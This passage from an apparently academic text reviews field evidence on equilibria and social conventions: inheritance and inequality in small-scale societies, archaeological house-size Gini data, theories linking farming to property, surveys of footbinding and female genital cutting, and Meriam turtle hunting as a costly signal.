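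A society can move from achieved to institutionalised inequality without changing its pattern of equilibria. Its members may still follow the same rule as before, such as leaving things with whoever has them, but the rule has larger effects once people own things that outlast them.

### Wealth that passes to children

*Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues, 2009) compared 21 populations of foragers, gardeners, herders and farmers. The gardeners grow crops, typically without ploughs and with little or no trade in land. The researchers measured material wealth (such as land and livestock), relational wealth (such as food-sharing partners) and embodied wealth (such as strength and hunting skill). For each measure, they estimated a coefficient, b, of how closely children's wealth followed their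 parents'.

If parents have twice the typical wealth, b = 0.6 means that their children can expect about 1.5 times the typical wealth and their grandchildren about 1.3 times. With b = 0.1, the children can expect only 7% more than is typical. The simple averages of the 43 estimates are:

| | Material | Relational | Embodied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foragers** | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| **Gardeners** | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
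| **Herders** | 0.67 | – | 0.07 |
| **Farmers** | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Some of these averages are based on very little data. Both estimates of foragers' material wealth come from one Indonesian fishing community, and one of the four estimates for herders comes from 21 pairs of parents and children. But the gap between 0.09 and 0.55 or more is too wide to attribute to a few weak estimates.

Foragers do pass some things on to their children. Among the Aché, the transmission coefficient for body weight was 0.51, close to the figure for farmers' land. But body weight varies much less than herd size, which can easily differ tenfold between neighbours.

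Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues also modelled how inequality builds up. In each generation, a family's wealth depends partly on its parents' wealth, partly on the population average and partly on luck, such as an illness or a good harvest. In the long run, the variance of the logarithm of wealth settles at

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-b^2}$$

where σ² measures the size of the strokes of luck. When b is high, old luck takes many generations to fade, so more of it accumulates.

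If luck varies equally in both groups, the herders' b of 0.67 gives a variance 80% higher than the gardeners' b of 0.09. If wealth has the usual skewed (log-normal) distribution and the gardeners' Gini coefficient is 0.25, the herders' would be 0.33. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues found a wider gap. Foragers and gardeners were about as equal as the most egalitarian industrial countries, while herders and farmers matched or exceeded the most unequal ones. Luck may vary more among herders and farmers, since a drought can kill a whole herd, but the researchers had no way to measure σ². Large herds may also grow faster than small ones, as *Inheritance and inequality among nomads of South Siberia* points out.

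In this model, inequality rises smoothly with b as long as b is below 1, so a move from gardening to herding changes inequality only in degree. The model contains no strategies, so the level at which inequality settles isn't an ESS. However, b may still depend on a game, because children can keep their parents' herd only if the neighbours let them.

The gardeners are the most informative group because they grow domesticated plants but pass on wealth much as foragers do. Gurven, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2010) concluded that domestication alone does not lead to inequality, and titled their paper *Domestication Alone Does Not Lead to Inequality*.

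### Rank and number of children

If farming made hierarchy more important, high-ranking men might also have begun to have more children than other men. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) tested this by combining 288 results from 46 studies. The measures of status were physical strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence. Reproductive success included the number of wives, births and surviving children. The average effect was 0.19 on a scale close to that of a correlation coefficient, so status accounted for less than 4% of the variation in reproductive success.

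| | Average effect | 95% interval | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foragers** | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 | 64 |
| **Gardeners** | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 | 108 |
| **Farmers** | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.34 | 101 |
| **Herders** | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.44 | 15 |

They found no significant difference between the four ways of life. The intervals are wide enough to hide a moderate one, especially for herders. But the results give no support to the idea that status mattered much less for reproduction before farming. (Among males of other primate species, the effect of rank on mating was far larger, at 0.80.)

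A correlation measures how reliably high-ranking men have more children, and it can be the same whether they have slightly more or many more. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* provides some evidence on the size of such differences. Across the 90 human populations it covers, inequality in the number of offspring hardly varied with how people made a living. One likely reason is that many farming societies expect monogamy. Another possible reason, suggested by von Rueden and Jaeggi, is that parents with land to leave limit their families so that each child inherits enough.

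These figures don't measure the payoff of seeking status, because a man's rank is the result of a competition, and the payoff of competing has to include the men who tried and failed. In a stable mix of Hawks and Doves, winning fights would correlate strongly with number of offspring, even though the two strategies do equally well on average.

### Measuring inequality by the size of houses

For earlier periods, archaeologists have to judge wealth from what people left behind. In *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) calculated a Gini coefficient for each of 1,173 sites, using the floor areas of 47,019 residences. The sites cover more than 10,000 years, and each had at least five houses from the same period.

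Three related studies used the same database. One of them, *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* (Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025), examined what floor area measures. It concluded that floor area tracked household income fairly well before industrialisation but gives only a minimum estimate of wealth inequality. Storage took up a smaller share of the space in larger houses, which suggests that richer families turned their surplus into coins, valuables or favours owed to them. The estimate is also low because the data count someone who owned ten houses as the occupant of one.

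Floor area has other weaknesses. A house may be large because many people lived in it, including servants. Ortman and colleagues found that societies with extended families had larger houses but not necessarily more unequal ones, so family size probably doesn't cause serious error overall. The housing of enslaved people is hard to find, which could make a very unequal town look more equal than it was.

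The Gini coefficient also gives little information about the kind of inequality. Suppose half the houses in a large village cover 40 square metres and the other half 120. The Gini coefficient is 0.25, the same as if the sizes were spread evenly from 20 to 140 square metres. The first village may have had two classes, while the second has no visible dividing line. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that a Gini coefficient can't show whether classes emerged.

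### A delay of more than a thousand years

Kohler and colleagues dated each site by how long crops had been common in its area:

| Time since crops became common | Sites | Average Gini | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before, or no farming** | 121 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| **0 to 1,500 years** | 367 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **1,500 to 3,000 years** | 335 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| **3,000 to 4,500 years** | 241 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
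| **More than 4,500 years** | 103 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Inequality typically rose about 1,500 years after crops became common, somewhat earlier in Asia and later in Europe. However, the rows don't follow the same societies through time. Almost a third of the sites in the third row are in Central Mexico, almost two-thirds of those in the fourth are in Britain, and none of those in the last are in the Americas. The delay is still credible because it also appears within separate regions.

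Nearly all of the increase in inequality took place in settlements that belonged to a hierarchy of villages, towns and capitals. Small independent settlements, with or without farming, kept a Gini coefficient of about 0.25 until larger societies absorbed or displaced them. In the several thousand years before the first large empires, large settlements had Gini coefficients about 0.10 higher than small ones.

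The delay makes it unlikely that a wealthy elite organised the change to farming, since such elites usually appeared long afterwards. The delay's implications for equilibria are less clear. The conditions that favour inequality may have developed slowly, with inequality following them. Or they may have arrived early, but customs of sharing held out until something disrupted them, just as a population can keep an old convention even after a different one has become better.

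### Scarce land and scarce labour

*Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality* (Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the first explanation. Where land is plentiful, a family can farm only as much as its members can work by hand, and it can't leave their labour to its heirs. With a team of specialised plough oxen, one farmer can work much more land. Land then becomes scarce, and the families that own it can pass it on. In the Americas, which had no plough animals, building terraces and irrigation works had a similar effect.

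Bogaard and colleagues classified sites by which of the two limited production, using evidence such as plant remains, signs of ploughing and written records:

| | Labour scarce | Land scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **All sites (734 and 442)** | 0.239 | 0.394 |
| **Asia** | 0.247 | 0.417 |
| **Europe** | 0.237 | 0.349 |
| **South America** | 0.239 | 0.488 |

Where labour remained scarce, the Gini coefficient stayed at about 0.25 however long people had been farming. The long delay before inequality rose therefore seems to be mostly the time it took for land to become scarce, so there is less need to suppose that a custom of equality persisted after conditions changed.

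Some societies also returned to economies limited by labour more than 3,000 years after farming became common. Sites of this kind, in places such as early Saxon England and medieval Zimbabwe, again had low Gini coefficients. If inequality showed strong hysteresis, it should have persisted after land stopped being scarce. But Roman government had also collapsed in England, so the change in farming can't explain all of the decline in inequality there.

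Inequality may also shape the economy. Bogaard and colleagues note that rulers such as the Inka took over and extended terraced land by force. In such cases, unequal power helped create the economy that then sustained unequal wealth.

New technology didn't always favour the rich. Kohler and colleagues found that riding animals were associated with more unequal houses, but iron smelting with more equal ones. Cheap iron tools may have helped poorer families produce more. Iron weapons may also have allowed rulers to raise larger armies, which gave ordinary people more bargaining power. During the first 1,500 years of farming, however, iron was associated with greater inequality, perhaps because few people had it yet. The same invention could therefore shift bargaining power in opposite directions at different stages of its spread.

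### Growth, hierarchy and government

The database provides little evidence that larger or richer societies are automatically more unequal. Ortman and colleagues found that a settlement's population explained only 6% of the variation in inequality, and average productivity 13%. Changes in productivity within a region were unrelated to changes in inequality. In Archaic Greece and among the Late Preclassic Maya, living standards rose while inequality fell.

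Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, tested whether political hierarchy was related to inequality. The number of levels in a state or other political unit explained 16% of the variation in inequality across all sites, and 27% at sites with at least 50 measured houses. The form of government explained about as much. At the sites with at least 50 measured houses, the number of levels and how concentrated power was together explained 42%.

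They also looked at 29 leading settlements with collective government in societies of three or more levels. Only two were more unequal than the trend for autocratic settlements at the same level. Athens, Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley were all large centres with fairly equal houses. This is some of the best evidence that institutions can limit inequality in a large society. But specialists judged the form of government partly from architecture, so a palace may have counted both as a sign of autocracy and as a very large house. Bogaard and colleagues found that collective government was associated with less inequality in several regions where land was scarce, but not in Mesoamerica or North America.

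Kohler and colleagues describe a largely cumulative increase in inequality, while Feinman and colleagues emphasise that regions followed different paths. The figures by period fit both descriptions. The average Gini coefficient rose from 0.22 to 0.37, and its standard deviation rose from 0.11 to 0.19, as some settlements became very unequal but many never did.

One would expect this growing spread if large farming societies had several stable arrangements open to them, but also if each had only one equilibrium, whose position depended on something archaeologists can't easily record, such as how readily a tenant could move away. Cases of collapse don't settle the matter, since inequality fell in England after Roman rule ended but rose in central Mexico after the decline of Teotihuacan.

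### Did farming need property?

The economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi first tried to connect this record to equilibrium theory in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013). They started with the puzzle of why people began to farm. The first farmers probably got no more food for an hour's work than foragers did, and in many places people became shorter and less healthy after they took up farming. A farmer also has to wait months for the harvest, and where everyone shares food, others can help themselves to it.

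Private property was hard to establish when people relied on wild food, which is usually scattered, so guarding it is difficult and claiming it starts quarrels. The Santa Fe Institute (2013), where Bowles works, summarises the argument as a rejection of single-cause explanations, because neither farming nor property could have produced the other by itself.

A simple example shows why farming and property might depend on each other. Suppose farming is worth 8 to a family that keeps its crop and nothing to a family that loses it, while foraging is worth 6. If a share x of the neighbours respect ownership, farming yields 8x on average, which beats foraging only when x is above 75%. Suppose also that insisting on ownership gains a family 4 when it deals with farmers and loses it 1 when it deals with foragers. The family then benefits on average only if more than 20% of families farm. A family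 that starts farming or claiming property among foragers who share everything therefore does worse than its neighbours, as does a family that gives up either habit among farmers with property.

This is a coordination game in which each convention consists of two habits, and it is hard to explain how any group moved from one convention to the other. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, argue that a few groups of settled foragers seem to have had private property already, perhaps because their food was concentrated enough to be worth guarding, and that these groups became the first farmers. If 80% of the people in such a group respected ownership, the first farmer in the example would earn 6.4, more than by foraging.

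Popular Archaeology's *Private property, not productivity, precipitated Neolithic agricultural revolution* adds that mutually recognised property limited harmful conflict, much as the Bourgeois rule does in Hawk–Dove. According to WGBH's *Why humans took up farming* (2013), staying in one place also made raising children easier, and farmers could have more of them.

If Bowles and Choi are right, the start of farming was a move to a different equilibrium. The main difficulty is that evidence for early property is indirect. Archaeologists can find a storeroom inside a house, but they can't observe whether the neighbours felt free to take grain from it. WGBH reports that Bowles himself called the account an informed theory. The simulation shows that the process could have worked, but it is much harder to show that it did. There are also few cases to test the account on, since people invented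 farming independently in only eight to ten regions.

Property alone was clearly not enough to produce farming. Some foragers in western North America privately controlled fishing sites on rivers and still didn't become farmers. This doesn't contradict the claim that farming needed property.

The theory also does not explain the later rise in inequality. Every family can own a garden and a storeroom of about the same size, and for more than a thousand years after farming began, house sizes were on average almost as equal as before. Bowles and Choi may have explained why people came to respect ownership, but other conditions had to change before some families owned much more than others.

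The 2013 paper suggests that the same approach might apply to the industrial revolution and today's information revolution. But those cases lack the original puzzle, because industrial machines greatly increased what people could produce in an hour.

### When the best land closes

*The economics of early inequality* (Dow and Reed, 2023) attributes inequality more to population than to farming. People settle wherever they can get the most food, and each new arrival leaves less for everyone else there. Once a group is large enough, it can keep outsiders away, and it may later let some of them in to work for a wage.

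Suppose a region has a good site, where L people produce 20 − L each, and a poor site, where they produce 10 − L each. Six people are enough to close a site.

| People in the region | Good site | Poor site |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5 people with 15 each | Empty |
| **8** | 6 insiders with 14 each | 2 people with 8 each |
| **11** | 6 insiders with about 14.2 each, 1 hired worker with 6 | 4 people with 6 each |

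With 8 people, the insiders don't hire anyone, because another worker would add only 7 to their output but would want at least the 8 available at the poor site. With 11 people, crowding has reduced the outsiders' income enough to make hiring worthwhile. As the population has grown steadily, the region has gone from open access to exclusion and then to two classes, with no change in technology or land quality.

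In this model, a gradual cause can produce a change in kind, and the model applies to settled foragers as well as farmers. That helps explain why some fishing peoples on the Northwest Coast of North America had house-size Gini coefficients as high as 0.38 without farming. The model's weakest point is its assumption that a group of a certain size can exclude outsiders without effort or loss. Dow and Reed defend this as a simplification, but it means the model assumes the cooperation among insiders that a game theorist would want to explain.

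### Looking for strategies in the ruins

Suppose archaeologists excavate a farming town and find a Gini coefficient of 0.39. The families in the small houses might have respected the property of the first settlers. They might have belonged to a group that had learned to ask for little, or they might have paid a leader to organise the irrigation. Or the differences might come from luck inherited over generations, with no bargaining between rich and poor. These explanations involve different strategies and payoffs, but each could produce the same pattern of house sizes.

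They do make different predictions about change. If new land opened up nearby, a leader would have to offer followers a better deal or lose them, so inequality should fall. But a convention about which group gets the larger share could survive if members of both groups moved to the new land and could still tell the groups apart. Archaeologists could look for places where new land opened up and compare the houses from before and after.

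Imprecise dating limits what archaeologists can detect. Feinman and colleagues assign each site to the midpoint of its period, and the trends that Kohler and colleagues describe extend over centuries. A convention that collapsed within ten years could look identical to one that weakened slowly over two hundred. Archaeologists can therefore be more confident that inequality rose after land became scarce than about whether it rose gradually or suddenly.

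To show that accepting a small share was an ESS, a researcher would need to know what happened to people who refused it, but there may never have been any physical evidence of this. In Dow and Reed's model, nobody tries to enter a closed site because everyone believes that the insiders would fight. If the threat deters everyone, it leaves no burned houses or injured skeletons, and the site looks the same as one that no outsider wanted to enter.

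## Surveys of footbinding and female genital cutting

Unlike archaeologists, researchers studying footbinding in China and female genital cutting in Africa can ask what happened to people who broke the custom, because many people who grew up with it have lived long enough to be interviewed. Chinese mothers usually began binding a girl's feet when she was between five and eight. They bent her smaller toes under and forced the sole toward the heel to produce a foot about four inches long. Female genital cutting means injuring or removing part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. In infibulation, its most severe form, the wound heals to leave only a small opening. Both customs cause lasting pain and can kill, yet parents who loved their daughters continued these practices for centuries.

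### A convention about marriage

Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argued that both customs are marriage conventions. In his account, they began in empires where the most powerful men kept many wives and concubines and wanted to be sure whose children they were supporting. Lower-ranking families copied the custom so that their daughters could marry upward. Eventually every respectable marriage required it, even long after the original reason had gone. Mackie compares the result to a theatre audience in which everyone stands because anyone who sat down alone would see nothing, even though they would all see at least as well if everyone sat.

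Efferson, Vogt and colleagues give a simple version of this coordination game in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*. Families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a marriage takes place only if both families follow the custom or neither does. Suppose a family gains 10 from a marriage and loses 4 by following the custom. If everyone follows it, each family gets 6, and a family that stops alone gets nothing. If a share p of families follow it, they get 10p − 4 on average, while the others get 10(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 70%, so once more than 30% of families have stopped, the rest do better by stopping too.

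Missionaries in China founded the first society against footbinding in 1874. Its members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Members' daughters could therefore marry other members' sons, so a group could keep refusing to bind even if it was too small to lead everyone else to stop. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

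Mackie's account makes several predictions:

1. Where families marry one another, nearly all of them follow the custom or nearly none do.
2. Many families follow it although they would rather not.
3. Education may change opinions long before it changes behaviour.
4. If the custom ends, it ends quickly.
5. A public pledge by enough families can end it.

The history of footbinding fits some of these well. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish it in 1665 and failed completely. But in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero by 1919. (Mackie gives these as figures for the whole population, but they must refer to successive groups of girls, since older women's feet could not recover.)

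Mackie cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students about female genital cutting. About 60% wanted to abolish it, and about 60% planned to have it done to their daughters, so at least a fifth must have held both views. He also cites a village in northern Sudan that switched from infibulation to a less severe form around 1969. Some infibulated women there were still single after their younger sisters and cousins, who had undergone the new form, had married.

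Mackie later wrote that villages in Senegal, beginning with Malicounda, had come up with the pledge themselves without knowing of his article. The Senegalese programme Tostan organised public declarations of this kind, and by 2011 it counted more than 5,000 villages that had given up cutting. UNICEF and other agencies also adopted the theory, so whether it is right affects how they spend a lot of money.

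### Girls who had to sit and spin

In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates argue that footbinding served to keep girls sitting at tasks such as spinning, and that mothers gave it up when cheap factory thread and cloth made this work worthless. They interviewed 1,943 elderly women in eight provinces, most of whom had bound feet. In all the places they studied, binding declined as a local textile industry or factory textiles from elsewhere arrived.

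One woman, who was eighty in 2008, said that when she was seven, her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field and told her that otherwise no family would want her as a bride. When they got home, her mother sat her down to spin. She later earned money or steamed bread by spinning for other people. Her account includes both marriage and work as possible reasons for the binding, but it doesn't show which mattered more to her mother.

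*Economic correlates of footbinding* uses two larger surveys, of 4,973 women in Sichuan and 2,710 in 11 other inland provinces. Girls who did handwork for sale, wages or exchange were 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet as other girls in the 11 provinces, and 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. The ratio can't be large where almost all girls had bound feet. If 90% of the other girls did, for example, it can't exceed 1.11. Still, these effects are modest for the supposed main cause, and the larger effect became uncertain when the researchers repeated their estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data. A mother's bound feet predicted her daughter's better than paid handwork did. In a small subsample, girls with bound feet spun no more cotton per day than others, although one would expect them to spin more if binding kept them at the wheel.

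In a review of Bossen and Gates's book, Jiao finds the link between factories and the end of binding convincing but doubts that mothers began binding to make girls work. Some girls were first bound as young as four or as old as fifteen, which doesn't match the age at which girls began handwork. Jiao also points out that Bossen and Gates didn't include marriage as a variable, so they can't say whether work or marriage mattered more.

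An earlier analysis of marriages, summarised in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, found that for most women binding made no significant difference to whether they married or whether they married into a better-off household. This counts against Mackie's account, but most of these women were born between 1905 and 1942, when the custom was already collapsing. Only 57% of them had ever had bound feet, and a penalty for unbound feet that their grandmothers would have faced may have disappeared. A more serious problem is that women continued to believe that binding led to a better marriage even as families gave it up, whereas in Mackie's account the custom ends because such expectations change.

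The surveys also cast doubt on whether the campaigns worked. Girls who had heard of a ban on footbinding were as likely to have bound feet as girls who hadn't. This is weak evidence about pledges, which work differently from bans, and a girl's knowledge is only a rough guide to her parents'. But Gates told Mackie that the women she surveyed almost never remembered any direct campaigning. Mackie replied that reformers could have influenced villagers indirectly, through the example of the elite.

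### Cheap thread and a pledge together

Mackie uses Tinghsien (Ding county) as an example of a convention that collapsed, but Bossen and Gates attribute the end of binding there to industry. The speed of the change doesn't show which explanation is right, because the price of homespun thread could also collapse quickly.

Mackie wrote that Gates's data "complement rather than contradict" his own account, and the simple marriage game can illustrate how the two could fit together. Suppose that binding a girl's feet also adds 3 to her family's payoff, through extra handwork. The payoff from binding is then 10p − 1, and 45% of families have to stop before the rest follow. If factory thread removes the gain from handwork, only 30% have to stop. A pledge by 35% of families would therefore fail before the factories and succeed afterwards. Factory thread alone would not end the custom, because a family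 that stopped by itself would still get 0 instead of 6.

A larger economic change could end footbinding without any pledge. If a daughter with natural feet could earn her family more than 6 extra, perhaps in a distant town, each family would do better to stop, regardless of what its neighbours did. This may have happened in villages where nobody remembered a campaign. To find out, researchers would have to compare places that had both cheap thread and pledges with places that had only one of them. The surveys recorded girls' work but not which families had pledged.

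### Cutting rates in Sudan

If cutting is a marriage convention, the share of girls cut in each community should be near 0 or near 100%. Efferson and colleagues tested this in 2013 in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira and published the results in *Science* in 2015. They avoided asking parents, who might have hidden the truth. Families in Gezira usually have girls cut before the girls start school and put henna on their feet at the time. The henna leaves traces on the toenails for weeks, so photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls entering school. Doctors also asked each girl during a routine examination whether she had been "purified".

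One community had a cutting rate of 100%, and the rates in the other 44 were spread between 0% and 100% with no visible gap. A statistical model with two types of community, cutting and non-cutting, fitted the data far worse than one in which every community had its own rate.

Efferson and colleagues asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. In every community, some said yes and others said no. The researchers added such differences to their model, along with the possibility that each community contained two separate marriage pools, one that cut and one that didn't. The model still had no stable mixture of cutting and non-cutting families.

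They also gave 2,260 adults a computerised test of how quickly they associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two opposing norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one, centred around neutral.

A collapsing convention could also produce intermediate rates. *The Saleema initiative in Sudan to abandon female genital mutilation* reports that 87% of Sudanese women aged 15 to 49 had been cut, with a modest decline among younger women. But if collapse is quick, few communities should be partway through it at any moment. For example, if it takes five years, and communities reach their tipping points at random times over fifty years, only about one in ten should be in transition at once. If collapse can take decades, the Gezira results are less of a problem, but the prediction of a quick end is wrong.

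### Pressure from other women

Conventions needn't be about marriage. In *Dynamics of change in the practice of female genital cutting in Senegambia*, Shell-Duncan, Wander and colleagues tested Mackie's account with about 300 interviews, 28 group discussions and a survey of 1,220 mothers in Senegal and The Gambia. In the survey, 72% disagreed that an uncut girl would have difficulty finding a husband. About 12% of marriages joined a cut woman to a man from a family without the tradition, or an uncut woman to a man from a family with it.

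The interviews revealed a different penalty, imposed by cut women, who insulted uncut women as ignorant and dirty and shut them out of ceremonies. A young wife who moves to her husband's village depends on the women there for help with children, money and disputes, and some women chose to be cut long after they had married. Shell-Duncan and colleagues call this a "peer convention". Older women benefit because young women defer to them in return for acceptance. If this account is right, a pledge among families that intermarry would not reach the people who enforce the custom, and it would be better to target networks of women of all ages.

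In *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020) used the same survey and called Efferson and colleagues' dismissal of the coordination account "premature". When they defined a community as people of one ethnic group in one village, cutting rates clustered near 0% and 100%, although about a third of communities were in between.

The definition matters because a village can contain two groups with opposite customs. If one group cuts 95% of its girls and another of equal size cuts 5%, the village rate is 50%, even though neither group is undecided. But the clustering is weaker evidence that families influence one another than it may seem, because members of an ethnic group share religious ideas and family traditions as well as social ties. If one group believed in cutting and another didn't, their rates would be far apart even if no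 family cared what its neighbours did.

### Influence without a tipping point

Several surveys show that families are more likely to cut their daughters where cutting is common. Wander and Shell-Duncan cite a 2005 study by Sarah Hayford, which found this in Kenya after allowing for differences in wealth, education and ethnicity. *Analysing Normative Influences on the Prevalence of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* uses the proportion of cut women in a girl's community as one measure of social norms in Senegal, and concludes that norms help sustain the practice.

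Influence of this kind doesn't have to create a tipping point. Suppose 30% of families would cut if none of their neighbours did, 70% would if all of them did, and the share rises evenly in between. If a share x of this generation cuts, the share in the next is 0.3 + 0.4x. The only stable rate is 50%. If a campaign stopped all cutting for one generation, the rates in the next three would be 30%, 42% and 47%, returning towards 50%. Two stable rates are possible only if, over some range, a rise of one percentage point in this generation's rate raises the next generation's by more than one point. Janet Howard and Mhairi Gibson found a continuous relationship and no threshold in West African surveys, in a 2017 study that Wander and Shell-Duncan also cite.

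*Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* (Myers, Gurmu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,163 adults, about half of whom also answered questions about their social ties. People were more likely to favour cutting if someone they chatted with, respected or could borrow money from also favoured it. Only 6.3% said they wanted it for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and most of those people thought that no more than a tenth of their neighbours agreed, so they don't seem to have been following what they believed was the majority view.

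Myers and colleagues take the low support as evidence against a coordination norm. But support would also be low where a convention had already collapsed, and people may have hidden their views because cutting is illegal in Ethiopia. Indirect questioning in the same population had suggested 22% support in 2016. In 2010, mothers there reported that 87% of their married daughters aged 35 or over had undergone cutting, compared with 53% of those under 25. This decline may be too slow for a convention, but as Myers and colleagues point out, nobody has specified how quickly the custom should vanish, so a conclusive test isn't yet possible.

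### When families want different things

The marriage game assumes that all families have the same private view of cutting. Mackie allowed for differences, noting that a few people who thought footbinding extremely evil could start a movement before the average family would join. Such differences also weaken the test used in Gezira. Suppose some families would never cut, some would always cut, and the rest do whatever the majority does:

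| | Never cut | Always cut | Follow the majority | Stable cutting rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Village A** | 40% | 5% | 55% | 5% or 60% |
| **Village B** | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% or 80% |
| **Village C** | 10% | 45% | 45% | 45% or 90% |

Although each village has two stable rates and a tipping point between them, a survey of many such villages could find rates from 5% to 90% without an obvious gap. The results from Gezira therefore rule out the simple convention that aid programmes had assumed, but not every kind of coordination. However, a modeller with enough freedom in what to assume about families' private wishes can fit almost any set of rates, so a single survey of rates can no longer prove the theory wrong.

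Private differences make a pledge harder to judge. If 80% of families in Village B practise cutting, the easiest to recruit are the 20% that would never cut anyway. A ceremony at which they all signed would look like progress but convert nobody, unless their neighbours hadn't known that such families existed. That is possible, because cutting is private, and for this reason Mackie thought pledges might be even more useful against cutting than against footbinding. To tip the village, the organisers need more than 30% of families to change their practice. Even then, the families that would always cut will continue, leaving 30% of girls at risk.

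### A milder custom as a step

Some communities have moved to a less severe form of cutting instead of stopping. In Somalia, according to Gulesci and colleagues, a form called Sunna has "almost completely displaced" infibulation, known there as Pharaonic cutting. Their paper *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (2025) models when a milder practice helps eliminate a harmful one and when it becomes a new norm. The outcome depends on how much people privately gain from each change compared with the social penalty for making it.

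A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose the severe form does a family 8 units of harm. Neighbours impose a penalty of 3 on a family that is one step away from the common practice, and 9 on a family that is two steps away. If the severe form is universal and there is no milder one, nobody stops, because stopping saves 8 and costs 9. With a milder form available, the result depends on how harmful it is:

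| Harm from the milder form | Net gain from switching to it | Net gain from then stopping altogether | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 − 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Cutting ends |
| 2 | 8 − 2 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | The milder form becomes the new custom |

A less harmful alternative makes the first step more attractive but weakens the reason to take another. Duarte describes the same danger in a summary for the Harvard Kennedy School. The displacement of infibulation in Somalia therefore benefits the girls who avoid it, but doesn't by itself show that Somalis are moving toward giving up cutting.

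### Choosing an intervention

Ideally, a survey would ask families what they would do if their neighbours behaved differently, because a family trapped in a convention would stop if the others did. Wander and Shell-Duncan came close to this when they compared what 820 women wanted with what the women expected to happen to girls in their families. Fewer than 1% opposed cutting but expected it to happen, whereas 44% supported cutting and didn't rule it out. Another 10% were supportive or undecided but expected no girl in the family to be cut.

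This is very different from the pattern among Mackie's Somali students, at least a fifth of whom disliked the custom but planned to follow it. A convention can produce sincere supporters, though. Mackie describes "belief traps", in which nobody dares to test a belief because the harm would be too great if it turned out to be true. Some people in Mali, for instance, believed that contact with an uncut woman's clitoris would kill a man. But if most families sincerely support cutting, a pledge can't be the first step, because few of them would want to sign it.

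Different reasons for the custom call for different remedies:

| Why families continue | What a survey should find | What is likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| **Daughters might not marry** | Uncut women marry later or less well | A pledge by families that intermarry |
| **Other women would exclude them** | Uncut wives get less help and respect | An agreement that includes older women |
| **They believe in it** | They would continue even if everyone else stopped | Changing beliefs about health, religion or femininity |
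| **It brings in income** | It declines when that income falls | Other ways for daughters to earn |

Efferson and colleagues tried to change beliefs by using the disagreements they had found within communities. *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, by Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, describes an experiment in which 7,729 people in 122 Sudanese communities each watched one of four feature-length films about an extended family. In three of the films, relatives argued about cutting; the fourth left the subject out. Compared with the fourth film, the one that covered both private values and marriage prospects improved attitudes to uncut girls a week later by about 0.11 on a scale from −2 to 2. The experiment didn't measure whether fewer parents then had their daughters cut.

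Mackie advised reformers and their funders to judge progress by attitudes instead of behaviour, since people may keep following a convention until enough of them are ready to abandon it together. This advice is sensible if cutting is a convention, which remains unresolved. If it isn't, a programme could report improving attitudes for years while just as many girls undergo cutting as before.

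## Field evidence on signals, from hunters to job applicants

A bound foot was almost impossible to fake, but most signals of skill, wealth or commitment are easier. In the models, these signals inform observers only as long as people who fake them would lose more than they gain. Field researchers can rarely control that loss, but they can study what people do when a season, a bank or a new technology changes it.

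### Turtles for a feast

The Meriam live on Mer, a small island in the Torres Strait between Australia and New Guinea. About 430 lived there in the 1990s, and they caught green turtles in two ways. From October to April, when turtles crawl onto the beaches to lay eggs, anyone could flip one over and take it home. Throughout the year, crews of men also chased turtles in open boats until one tired and a "jumper" leapt into the water to seize it. A hunt leader organised the boat and fuel, directed the chase and got the credit.

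In *The hunting handicap*, Bliege Bird, Smith and Bird (2001) compared the yields of the two methods during the nesting season. They converted the money spent on fuel into the amount of meat it would buy in the island's shop.

| Kilocalories per person per hour | Before sharing | After sharing |
|---|---|---|
| **Collecting for the household** | 21,875 | 5,068 |
| **Collecting for a feast** | 16,913 | 1,329 |
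| **Hunting for the household** | 8,061 | 814 |
| **Hunting for a feast** | 10,607 | −1,633 |

Hunters who supply a turtle for a feast deliver it whole and keep none of it, so they end up with less food than if they had stayed at home. A typical feast feeds about 175 people. If the men only wanted to feed the guests, they could net sardines, which yield about 11,000 kilocalories an hour with no risk of catching nothing.

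The hunters do get a reputation. Islanders told researchers that they couldn't name the best turtle collectors, because "everyone is good if they work hard". But they readily named the best hunters, and three men received 38 of the 96 nominations. Guests can recall years later who led the hunt for a particular feast, while they refer to the rest of the crew as "the boys".

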